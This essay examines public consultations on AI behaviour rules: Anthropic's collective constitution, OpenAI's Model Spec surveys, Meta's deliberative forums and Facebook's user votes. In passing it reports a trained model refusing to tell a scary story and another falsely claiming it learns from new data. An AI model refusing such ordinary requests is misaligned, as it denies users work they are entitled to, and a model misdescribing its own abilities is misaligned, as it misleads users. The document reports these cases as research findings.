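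The organisers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. In pilots without them, people had often been confused and had proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Seven of the statements came from the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude. The others covered a range of opinion, including the views that the AI should put marginalised communities first and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

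Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This may be too optimistic. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the finished constitution, either nearly unchanged or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own principles. One of the five, which asks for the response that is "least threatening or aggressive", appears in the same words in both constitutions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the platform, also acknowledge in their paper *Polis* that early statements tend to collect more votes. Those extra votes were not necessarily in favour, and participants did reject several seeds. Still, some of the similarity between the two constitutions arose because the organisers had put the company's ideas to the vote.

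Moderators then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote statements where they could. The Collective Intelligence Project did this alone, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, published before the paper. Some of the decisions concerned substance. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a training document, but the removal also kept the other participants from saying whether they would want a chatbot to report its users, an important question that the company could have answered separately.

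### How the consensus score works

Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. Polis works out the groups from the votes alone. As Small and colleagues explain, it records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. An algorithm divides the map into two to five clusters, and in this case it found two.

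The score is the product of the groups' probabilities of agreeing:

Group-aware consensus = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

P₁ is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agrees with the statement, and so on for each of the n groups. To avoid reading too much into a few votes, Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes. If ten people in a group voted on a statement and nine agreed, the group's estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.9. The correction has little effect once there are hundreds of votes.

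The scores had no obvious cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and worked down the list of public statements until they had 95 ideas as well, mainly because they expected training to go more smoothly if the two documents were similar in length and density. The company's text therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The last statements included scored about 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements were excluded.

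Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another group of the same size agree with a statement. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and just misses the cut-off, even though 85% of all participants support it. A statement with exactly 85% support in both groups scores 0.7225 and also misses. If the algorithm had found three groups, each with 85% support, the score would have been 0.61. The cut-off would also have moved, because it depended on the number of ideas, but some statements could have changed places. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

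The method protects minorities, as intended. Suppose 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement, as do half of a group of 100. Overall support is 90.5%, but the score is only 0.475. The smaller group has blocked the statement, whereas the 30 raters in the basic income example could do very little about the majority. But a small group can't get a principle adopted if the larger group dislikes it, even if the small group cares about it.

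As a result, the score filters out the most contested questions. Participants voted on one statement that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the constitution takes no position. It does include requests for the response that has "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile".

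Huang and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. They found little polarisation, measured as 1 minus the difference between the share of voters who agree with a statement and the share who disagree. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. But the PRISM answers are a reason for caution, because people who all asked for truthfulness wanted quite different things. Huang and colleagues themselves note that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

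### From public statements to a trained model

The statements still needed editing before Anthropic could train on them. The team merged those that expressed similar ideas, so that no idea would count for more merely because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic was not sure this was right, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion more faithfully. Unlike comparisons, which record that many people want the same thing but not why, this process kept people's words but discarded how many people had written them. Every principle that passed the cut-off then had equal weight, whether participants considered it vital or merely harmless.

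The team also reworded each statement as an instruction to choose between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the format turns absolute rules into relative ones. One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident of it. The resulting principle is to choose the response *least likely* to provide information without that confidence, so one response is chosen even if both contain guesswork. The finished text, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution.

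In training, a grader model used the principles to choose the better response in each pair, and a preference model, which does the same job as a reward model, learned from those choices. This turned the public's statements into pairwise comparisons. The principles included no rule for resolving conflicts, such as the one between openness "without filter" and a ban on advice about breaking the law. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and said that these would need much more human care in practice.

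Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the data from human raters about which answers were helpful, which made the comparison fair. But this meant both models learned from the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of them. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" but noticed it too late to fix.

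The models' behaviour also depended on choices that were in neither constitution, such as how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Participants had voted for both, but the researchers decided how much of each the model would have. When a user typed "hey", an early version replied with an apology for its previous responses, describing them as inappropriate and harmful. The training data had contained so many examples about avoiding harm that harmlessness counted for much more than helpfulness. The researchers reduced the weight of those examples until the balance seemed right to human evaluators, and found that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected.

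### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's listed things to avoid. Anthropic's had principles with no close match in the public's, such as one against giving medical advice.

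Changing the constitution made almost no difference to the models' abilities:

| Test | Model trained on the public constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness", Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

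Elo points, familiar from chess, are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. Here they come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The zero point is the score of an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2. A model that leads another by 22 points is preferred in about 53% of comparisons.

It is unclear which model people rated as less harmful. Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in their results table, which would make the company's model worse, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would make it better. They then conclude that people found the company's model slightly more *helpful*. They describe the gap as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference, so the safest conclusion is that any difference was small.

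The clearest result concerned social bias. A test called BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer a question. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, religion, nationality and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as "clear but small". It was comparatively large for disability, which the researchers suggest may be due to the public's emphasis on accessibility. A general tendency to withhold judgment might also have helped, since the correct answer to these questions is that there is no way to tell.

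The same tendency appeared in a comparison with opinion polls. Both models' answers to survey questions were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. But the public constitution made the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, apparently because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their politics, and a developer that trained a model to imitate the average poll response would have missed that.

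Two of the researchers wrote prompts that they expected to show how the models differed in conversation, so the examples are not typical. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained why it wasn't, and the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. Most people would probably prefer the explanation.

Participants might not have wanted some of the other results. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it refused to tell a very scary story. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. Another principle was to prefer responses that show learning from mistakes. When a researcher asked the model trained on this principle whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it became smarter the more data it saw. The other model correctly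 said that it did not learn from new experiences. A popular principle seems to have encouraged a misleading answer, even though several other principles called for the truth. Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution, so they could not say how common such cases were.

### Why the organisers did not teach the participants

The organisers repeatedly chose cleaner data over giving participants more chance to learn, usually for understandable reasons. Most importantly, they screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the last month and read news about it in the last four months. The body of the paper presents these as alternatives, but its appendix shows that people had to meet both.

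Huang and colleagues added the filter because they had data problems in pilots without it, even after trying other ways of educating participants about the topic. They did not expect it to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently talked and read about the technology. The participants may have resembled US adults in age and income, but they were all interested in AI, and many US adults were not.

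It is hard to tell from the pilots whether teaching people about AI would have helped. Anthropic says that people without the background were confused, and quotes a submission that begins "The first time you have a chance at the top" and then mentions going on vacation. The paper's appendix calls such submissions "spammy". The quoted one looks more like predictive text entered to fill a box than a misunderstanding of AI, and no briefing would have helped with that. If most of the bad submissions were like this, the filter may have worked by selecting attentive people, and the pilots provide little evidence about whether the others could have learned enough to take part.

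Participants also could not talk to each other. Polis leaves out reply threads on purpose. Small and colleagues explain that this makes it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic, and the activists who first used the platform for national policy in Taiwan wanted to avoid moderating long, nested arguments. But in Taiwan, Polis was one stage of a longer process. When the government was deciding how to regulate Uber in 2015, taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers voted on each other's statements before the process moved to face-to-face discussion. In the American experiment, the votes went to the researchers, who turned them into training material.

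Participants may still have learned something. Unlike a rater working alone, each of them read dozens of statements, many by strangers, and some of these must have been new to them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that one of the tool's goals is to help participants understand where they stand in relation to others. Organisers can do this by showing people the map of opinion groups as they vote. Huang and colleagues describe their website as having instructions, a voting box, answers to common questions and a feedback form, but do not mention a map. A participant who disagreed with a statement could not ask its author to defend it.

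The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said it was more excited about the process than about the resulting model. It also argued that written principles let the public understand the rules an AI follows, which is plausible because anyone can read the 75 principles, unlike a reward model. But the researchers ran five kinds of evaluation on the models and did not test whether participants knew more about AI afterwards or better understood people in the other opinion group. The experiment is therefore evidence that the public can supply usable training data, but it does not show whether participants learned anything from supplying it.

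Huang and colleagues recognise much of this. They say that discussion could have produced "a more reflective public voice", and that they could have shown participants examples of how a model behaves. For communities with little exposure to generative AI, they recommend more education about what such systems can and cannot do, and more time for deliberation. That advice seems to apply equally to the Americans they screened out. Following it would also have improved the data. A participant who had seen a chatbot refuse to tell a ghost story could have said whether she meant that when she voted for a less scary AI. She would also have learned how a rule that sounds harmless can change what a model does.

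## How much has public input changed what AI companies do?

Anthropic trained a model on the public constitution as an experiment and did not release it as a product. Public input has influenced the systems people use only if it led a company to do something it would not have done anyway. If a survey finds that people like a rule the company has already written, the rule and the chatbot stay the same. Companies also often revise their rules for other reasons, so a change that follows a survey may have had a different cause.

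### One principle out of 75

In March 2024, about five months after publishing the experiment, Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and disclosed that one principle in their constitution came from the public's version. The principle told Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. This was real influence, because Anthropic put a principle that members of the public had endorsed into a product with a very large number of users.

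But it was one principle out of 75. About half the ideas in the public's document overlapped with what Anthropic already had, and the company alone decided which of the others to use. The participants could not argue for a different choice.

Anthropic's announcement of its January 2026 constitution mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. The company has meanwhile heard from far more people than the 1,002 who voted in 2023. In December 2025 it published a study in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. A few months later it published a study of about 81,000 Claude users, who described their hopes and worries about AI.

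Open-ended interviews can reveal problems that nobody at the company had thought to ask about, which is hard to do by having people vote on a list of statements. They are less useful for deciding on a rule. If someone tells Anthropic that she fears losing her job to AI, that is important to know, but it doesn't determine what Claude should do when her employer asks for help automating her department. Anthropic has to work that out, and 81,000 conversations leave it wide discretion.

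### OpenAI pays for ideas

OpenAI began by paying outsiders to invent methods of consultation. It announced the programme in May 2023 and described the results in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries and gave each team $100,000. Several teams built tools for group discussion. Another had participants distribute voting tokens across statements to show how strongly they felt about each.

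Some of the findings suggest that it is risky to base rules on a single survey. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and optimism was associated with more support for how models behave. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other languages because speech recognition worked badly for those languages.

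A team called Collective Dialogues worked with American participants to produce guidelines on several topics, including vaccine information, and every guideline had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. Yet a few people in each session thought it wrong to restrict which questions an AI assistant can answer, whatever the reason, and they strongly disliked the results of majority voting.

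Participants can be very satisfied with this kind of process. In *What are human values* (2024), a paper on another method of eliciting values from the public, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% considered the result fair even if the group had not voted their own value the wisest. A process could achieve these figures without a company ever using its output.

OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems, and would run pilots of the grant teams' prototypes. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says that early insights from these pilots "directly informed some modifications" to the Spec, but doesn't say which ones. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the changes mattered or whether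 the company would have made them anyway.

### What OpenAI asked in 2025

The collective alignment study of August 2025 had roughly 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and came originally from more than 50. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 questions a user might ask a chatbot. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

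OpenAI chose the topics. The questions were synthetic and covered 12 principles from the February 2025 Spec that people might reasonably dispute, such as those on erotica, empathy and the expression of uncertainty, according to Hitzig and colleagues. A model came up with different views of an ideal answer, then wrote answers to suit them. Participants could add their own criteria, but only for judging answers to the question in front of them, so someone who cared mostly about how long a chatbot should remember private conversations had no obvious place to raise it.

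Participants did not read the Spec, so to compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers according to the Spec. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

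OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people, so this result shouldn't be read as 80% approval of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would have helped to separate the effect of the training from that of the Spec. But the questions were deliberately contentious, and people would probably have agreed with the Spec more often on ordinary requests. A high score shows that the company's existing rules already suited these participants fairly well, so their influence has to be found in the other 20%.

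### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked at the rankings and the reasons people gave, proposed a change to the Spec, and passed the edited text to the ranker. The proposal was kept if the ranker then agreed with participants more often.

Suppose most participants prefer an answer that contains a speech supporting a named politician, but the ranker puts a refusal first because the Spec doesn't mention named politicians. The reasoning model might propose a sentence that explicitly allows such speeches. The ranker then ranks the answers again with the new sentence added to the Spec. If the speech now comes first, agreement with participants rises and the proposed sentence goes forward.

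OpenAI tried this with large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and with one conversation at a time, which allowed the model to reason in more depth about subtle points. The two versions produced much the same proposals, but both depended on how the ranker interpreted the Spec. In the example, the new sentence might only correct a misreading that no OpenAI employee shared, and a different ranker might not have needed it.

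In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and drafted a change. A model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported the intent behind the change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The researcher could draw conclusions that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the method requires a lot of human reading, and OpenAI doubts that it would work with many more participants.

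Either way, somebody or something had to guess what general rule a participant had in mind when she ranked four specific answers. OpenAI concedes that this "is not an exact science" and that it could be sure only by going back to ask people about the proposed change and its effects. It did not do so before deciding, so the participants never confirmed the final proposals that the company attributed to them.

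### What the company accepted

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering what participants wanted alongside product changes already under way, safety policy and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. The research team revised the proposals throughout the review. OpenAI distinguished clarifications of existing principles from changes to the principles themselves. When it announced its decisions, it also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those at what it then called the platform level, which users and outside developers cannot override.

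The best-documented change that OpenAI accepted concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and explicitly covers any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

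The new wording appeared in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In one example, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why a candidate is the best choice in an election, and the approved response is to write it. If models had been refusing such requests because the old text was unclear, this was a useful improvement, but it clarified OpenAI's policy without changing it.

Other passages in the same version match disagreements in the survey. One example of an approved response is a paragraph against "conversion therapy", which fits participants' views on criticising pseudoscience. Under another passage, the model should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. In the example, someone who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope.

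The survey may have helped bring about the rope example, since the researcher had drawn a similar conclusion from its results. But OpenAI might well have made the change anyway. The company describes closer attention to indirect signs of self-harm as part of a wider effort to improve how ChatGPT handles mental distress, and as a longstanding goal that it had now made more explicit.

### What the company turned down

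OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences in two areas. According to OwnYourAI, many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular people, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports the same two decisions.

On political content, OpenAI cited the risk of individualised targeting on a huge scale. In an example in the October 2025 Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him information relevant to his interests and the general case for Candidate Y, but it must not build a personal argument around him. If it did, a campaign could pretend to be this man and collect messages designed to work on people like him. OpenAI also forbids campaigns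 from using its products to produce individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a human checks each one first.

This is a serious reason, but a participant who looked at one conversation, in which a father asked for help with his own decision, had little cause to think of it. OpenAI says its study was not designed to account for such wider effects, but it could have designed the study to show people the example of the fake father, explain the risk and ask whether they still wanted tailored arguments. The company would then have had either public support for its rule, if most people had changed their minds, or a harder but better-informed decision to make.

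The decision on erotica was less of a rejection, because OpenAI agreed with participants in principle but said it needed more research and product work to allow erotica responsibly. The October 2025 Spec kept the rule that models should not write erotica except in suitable contexts, such as science or art, and said the company was "exploring" how to allow it for adults. It also noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024. Survey participants were therefore repeating a request that OpenAI had already heard and largely accepted.

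Both refusals concerned rules that users cannot override, which fits OpenAI's remark about the hierarchy. Yet OpenAI found the clarification about political speeches easy to accept, even though it changed one of these rules at the very top level. Three decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the company's own view of a proposal mattered more than how many participants supported it.

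### The participants who came back

In a follow-up study that Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked new answers to 140 of the original questions. The researchers wanted to test whether the criteria people had written the first time predicted which answers they would prefer. Participants did not review OpenAI's proposed changes to the Spec, though the study gave OpenAI an early chance to ask about them.

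For each question, participants compared the answer that had done best in the first study with two rewrites of it. A model wrote one rewrite using the participants' criteria and the other only to make the answer more helpful and clear. The researchers scored every answer against the criteria. Participants preferred the answer with the higher score in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would have got 50%. The scores were better at predicting the group's overall ranking, matching it on about three-quarters of pairs. The scores worked about as well for newcomers as for people who had helped write the criteria.

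The researchers also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. On the pruned version of the criteria, the models generally satisfied about two of the four for each question. OpenAI can use these scores to find where its models depart from what these people wanted, and why. On a question from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about being gay, for example, one model scored below another because it left out an explicit expression of unconditional love and a short script for the conversation.

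Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, not as a training target. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that cover every criterion, or might pick up the participants' prejudices. This caution is reasonable, but it means the second round gave the public no new way to change a rule.

In March 2026, OpenAI said its investment in public feedback, including collective alignment, helps to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. It reported many changes to the Spec based on public feedback, but grouped together feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations, so readers cannot tell how much the surveys contributed. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Members of the public can comment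 on the Spec and, because OpenAI has placed it in the public domain, write their own version, but they have no part in approving the one OpenAI uses.

### Meta's forums

Meta has held larger and more thorough consultations than OpenAI, but they have led to fewer visible changes in its products. In 2022 it brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. Its 2023 forum on chatbots was a Deliberative Poll run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with more than 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

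A majority of participants in the 2023 forum accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers and behave like humans, as long as users know about it. Jennifer Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, reports these results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* and says the company's teams "have been reviewing these findings" because they can help plan future work. She doesn't name a product or rule that changed.

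Even if the participants influenced Meta, these findings would make that hard to detect. A company that sells personalised services probably wants its chatbots to remember conversations, so if Meta's chatbots later do this, the participants' approval may have encouraged the company or may simply have been convenient for it. A finding that went against Meta's interests would be a much better test. The participants did approve on the condition that people be informed, and someone could check how prominently Meta's products tell users what they remember.

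Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers tools for public participation, observed part of the 2023 forum. Meta and Stanford staff had chosen the topics together, and Meta had not committed in advance to any particular follow-up. Most of the participants the observer saw were enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to the results. Governments often promise only to "consider" what a citizens' panel recommends, and some do little afterwards, but voters can punish a government for that in a way they can't punish a company.

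Yet Meta has voluntarily given up some control. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a panel whose members have included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, to rule on disputes about posts and accounts. Meta has pledged to follow the board's decisions on the cases it hands over entirely, unless doing so would break the law. On other matters the board only makes recommendations. Meta drew criticism for not following a recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had threatened his opponents with violence. The board's members are not a cross-section of the public, but the arrangement is evidence that a company can bind itself to decisions made by outsiders.

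### When Facebook let its users vote

Facebook once went further and offered all its users a binding vote. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to let it keep people's content for ever, even after they closed their accounts. Users protested, and within weeks Facebook restored the old terms. It then drafted new ones, invited comments and put the result to a vote that April. Under a new procedure, Facebook would also hold a vote on any future proposed change to the terms that drew comments from more than 7,000 users, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of all active users took part.

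No vote came anywhere near that figure:

| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | About 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | Adopted them |
| June 2012, on changes to its terms and data policy | About 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012, on further changes, including an end to voting | About 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against | Adopted them |

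By the last vote, Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have required some 300 million of them to take part, almost 450 times as many as did. Facebook had promised users a formal say, but its own growth made the condition for it harder to meet every year. It then used its discretion to abolish the vote against the wishes of nearly nine-tenths of those who voted. It said the system had come to reward the number of comments over their quality. Facebook replaced the vote with online events about privacy and ways for users to put questions to its chief privacy officer.

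Facebook had some grounds for ending binding user votes. Campaigners had urged people to leave comments to trigger the 2012 votes, and the 0.07% of users who voted in December surely cared more about privacy than most users. It isn't obvious that they should have been able to bind everyone else. But low turnout is a reason to choose voters in a better way, not necessarily to stop letting them decide. A random sample of 1,000 users would have been far more representative than 669,000 volunteers, and Facebook could have agreed to follow its decision. Meta's later forums used random selection but dropped the possibility of a binding result.

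### Who could say no

The consultations differ most in what the company had to do with the answers:

| Case | Who set the question? | Who could refuse the answer? | What could participants find out afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes, 2009–2012 | Facebook, though users' comments could trigger a vote | Facebook, unless more than 30% of active users voted | The count and the company's decision |
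| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, with statements added by participants | Anthropic | The full text, the test results and the principle used in Claude 3 |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta | The poll results, but no resulting product change |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Examples of accepted and rejected proposals, with reasons |

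OpenAI deserves some credit for the last entry because it published its reasons for rejecting a popular proposal and released the data. Other researchers can check its interpretation, and someone who thinks the risk of political targeting is exaggerated can challenge the decision by pointing to what participants wanted. Meta's participants learned what their group thought, but not what the company concluded from it.

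In these consultations, no company clearly adopted a rule it had opposed. Anthropic accepted a principle about disability that it had no evident reason to resist, and OpenAI clarified a permission it already gave. Companies seem to have treated the public's answers as information they could use when they found it helpful. The clearest episode of people forcing a company to back down was the protest of February 2009, when Facebook withdrew its new terms before it had offered anyone a vote.

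## What do people learn when they deliberate about AI?

A forum may teach its participants something even if it changes nothing at the company. Meta's forums offer the best chance to test this, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gave participants a short quiz about AI before they met and another afterwards.

### How a forum works

In October 2023, the lab held a forum on how chatbots should behave. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third said they would be interested in taking part. The researchers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 attended. Another 1,108 people formed a control group, which answered the surveys without being briefed or joining a discussion.

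The organisers sent participants a 50-page pack that explained the basics of chatbots and introduced the topics. The agenda contained 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. One was that a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, even if the person doesn't know it is doing so. Over a weekend, participants attended two online sessions of about three hours each. They talked in small groups, agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and heard the answers. Afterwards they took the survey again.

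The small groups had no human chair. Democracy Technologies, whose observer watched some of them, describes rooms of 8 to 12 people. To speak, participants clicked a button to join a queue, and each then had 45 seconds. A disembodied voice announced each topic. The software transcribed the conversation, flagged language that might be offensive and nudged people who had not spoken.

One group discussed whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker saw no problem and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, but on reflection thought it might do less harm than prostitution. Other conversations went less well. Many participants didn't realise they could end their 45-second turns early, so their groups sat in silence until the time ran out. Some people kept their cameras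 off and never spoke while the observer was watching.

Time was also short. Even if the groups had spent all six hours on the proposals, with no expert panels, they would have had less than ten minutes per proposal. In a group of ten, it takes seven and a half minutes for everyone to take one full turn speaking.

Later forums used the same format. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025, 319 people in the United States and 261 in India discussed AI wearables, mainly glasses like those Meta sells. They considered what the glasses should record and who should make the rules. This time participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the Americans and 85.2% of the Indians did.

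### What the quizzes found

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported the American results of the 2025 forum separately from the Indian ones, which appear in a companion report, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | US, before | US, after | India, before | India, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.7 |
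| What AI wearables are | 46.1 | 60.3 | 35.2 | 33.4 |
| What hallucinations are | 38.4 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 47.9 |
| How AI models learn | 40.0 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 42.3 |
| What data language models use | 12.0 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

In a group of 319, the American gains mean that about 88 more people could say what frontier AI is (the most advanced models) and 53 more could define a hallucination (a false or nonsensical output, often one that sounds convincing). About 23 more knew how models learn. Only four or five more knew what data language models use, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

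This forum taught people some vocabulary but not much about how AI works, and the lab reaches a similar conclusion. Some of the vocabulary is useful. Someone who has learned what "hallucination" means has a reason to check what a chatbot tells her about her medication, though knowing the industry's name for its best models is less useful.

The forum asked participants what personal information they would share to help develop AI, so it also matters that so few people knew what data developers use to train it. Without knowing that, people will find it hard to judge what might happen to a video of their kitchen. They can still judge whether they mind a stranger's glasses filming them on the bus, and they may not need to understand more than that to answer many of the forum's questions.

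The 2023 results on technical knowledge are more encouraging, at least in some countries. The share of Germans who knew what data language models use rose from 27.7% to 41.3%, and the share who could explain hallucinations rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. Americans improved less on the data question, from 19.5% to 24.4%. In Brazil, the share who could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%.

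The briefing materials may explain some of the difference between the two years. In 2023, the pack contained all the information needed to answer the quiz. The briefing topics listed in the American report on the glasses forum include definitions of frontier AI and wearables, and the technology's uses and limitations. Americans improved most on the definition of frontier AI. If the pack had included two good pages on training data, people might have done better on that question too.

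Chang and colleagues also noticed that, on questions with a single right answer, fewer people chose "Don't know" as scores rose. They infer that participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge, not necessarily correcting mistakes. That would fit the poor 2025 results on data if many people already had a wrong idea of what models learn from, but the published scores don't separate wrong answers from "Don't know" answers.

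The 2024 forum seems to have followed the same pattern. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants understood some facts about AI better but still struggled with the more technical ones, such as those about hallucinations.

Five multiple-choice questions can't measure everything people might learn from a conversation. In the 2025 survey, 91.4% of Indian participants and a majority of Americans agreed that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. Mill would have cared more about this kind of learning than about the definition of frontier AI. But participants were only reporting their own impressions. The lab could have tested whether they had learned this by asking each person, before and after the weekend, to state the best argument for a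 proposal they opposed.

### Taught or persuaded?

Meta paid for these forums in some form and sells AI products, so it has an interest in participants thinking well of AI. The broadest measure in the surveys was whether participants thought AI had a positive impact on people's everyday, working and personal lives. The share who agreed rose in all ten country samples that the American report lists, and in the 2025 Indian sample. The smallest increase was 1.1 percentage points, in South Africa in 2024, and the largest was 11.8, in Turkey the same year. Among Americans in 2025, the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

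If the forums had no effect and each sample was as likely to fall as to rise, eleven increases in a row would happen about once in 2,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. People may have learned something, come under pressure or changed for some other reason.

People can come to think better of AI without being manipulated. Participants in the glasses forum discussed turning text into speech for people with poor sight. Someone who hadn't known that glasses could do this learned something true, and would probably like them a little more. Trying the technology may have had a similar effect. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in every country after the 2023 forum. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the 2024 forum. Using chatbots is a good way to find out what they do, but AI companies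 also want more people to use them.

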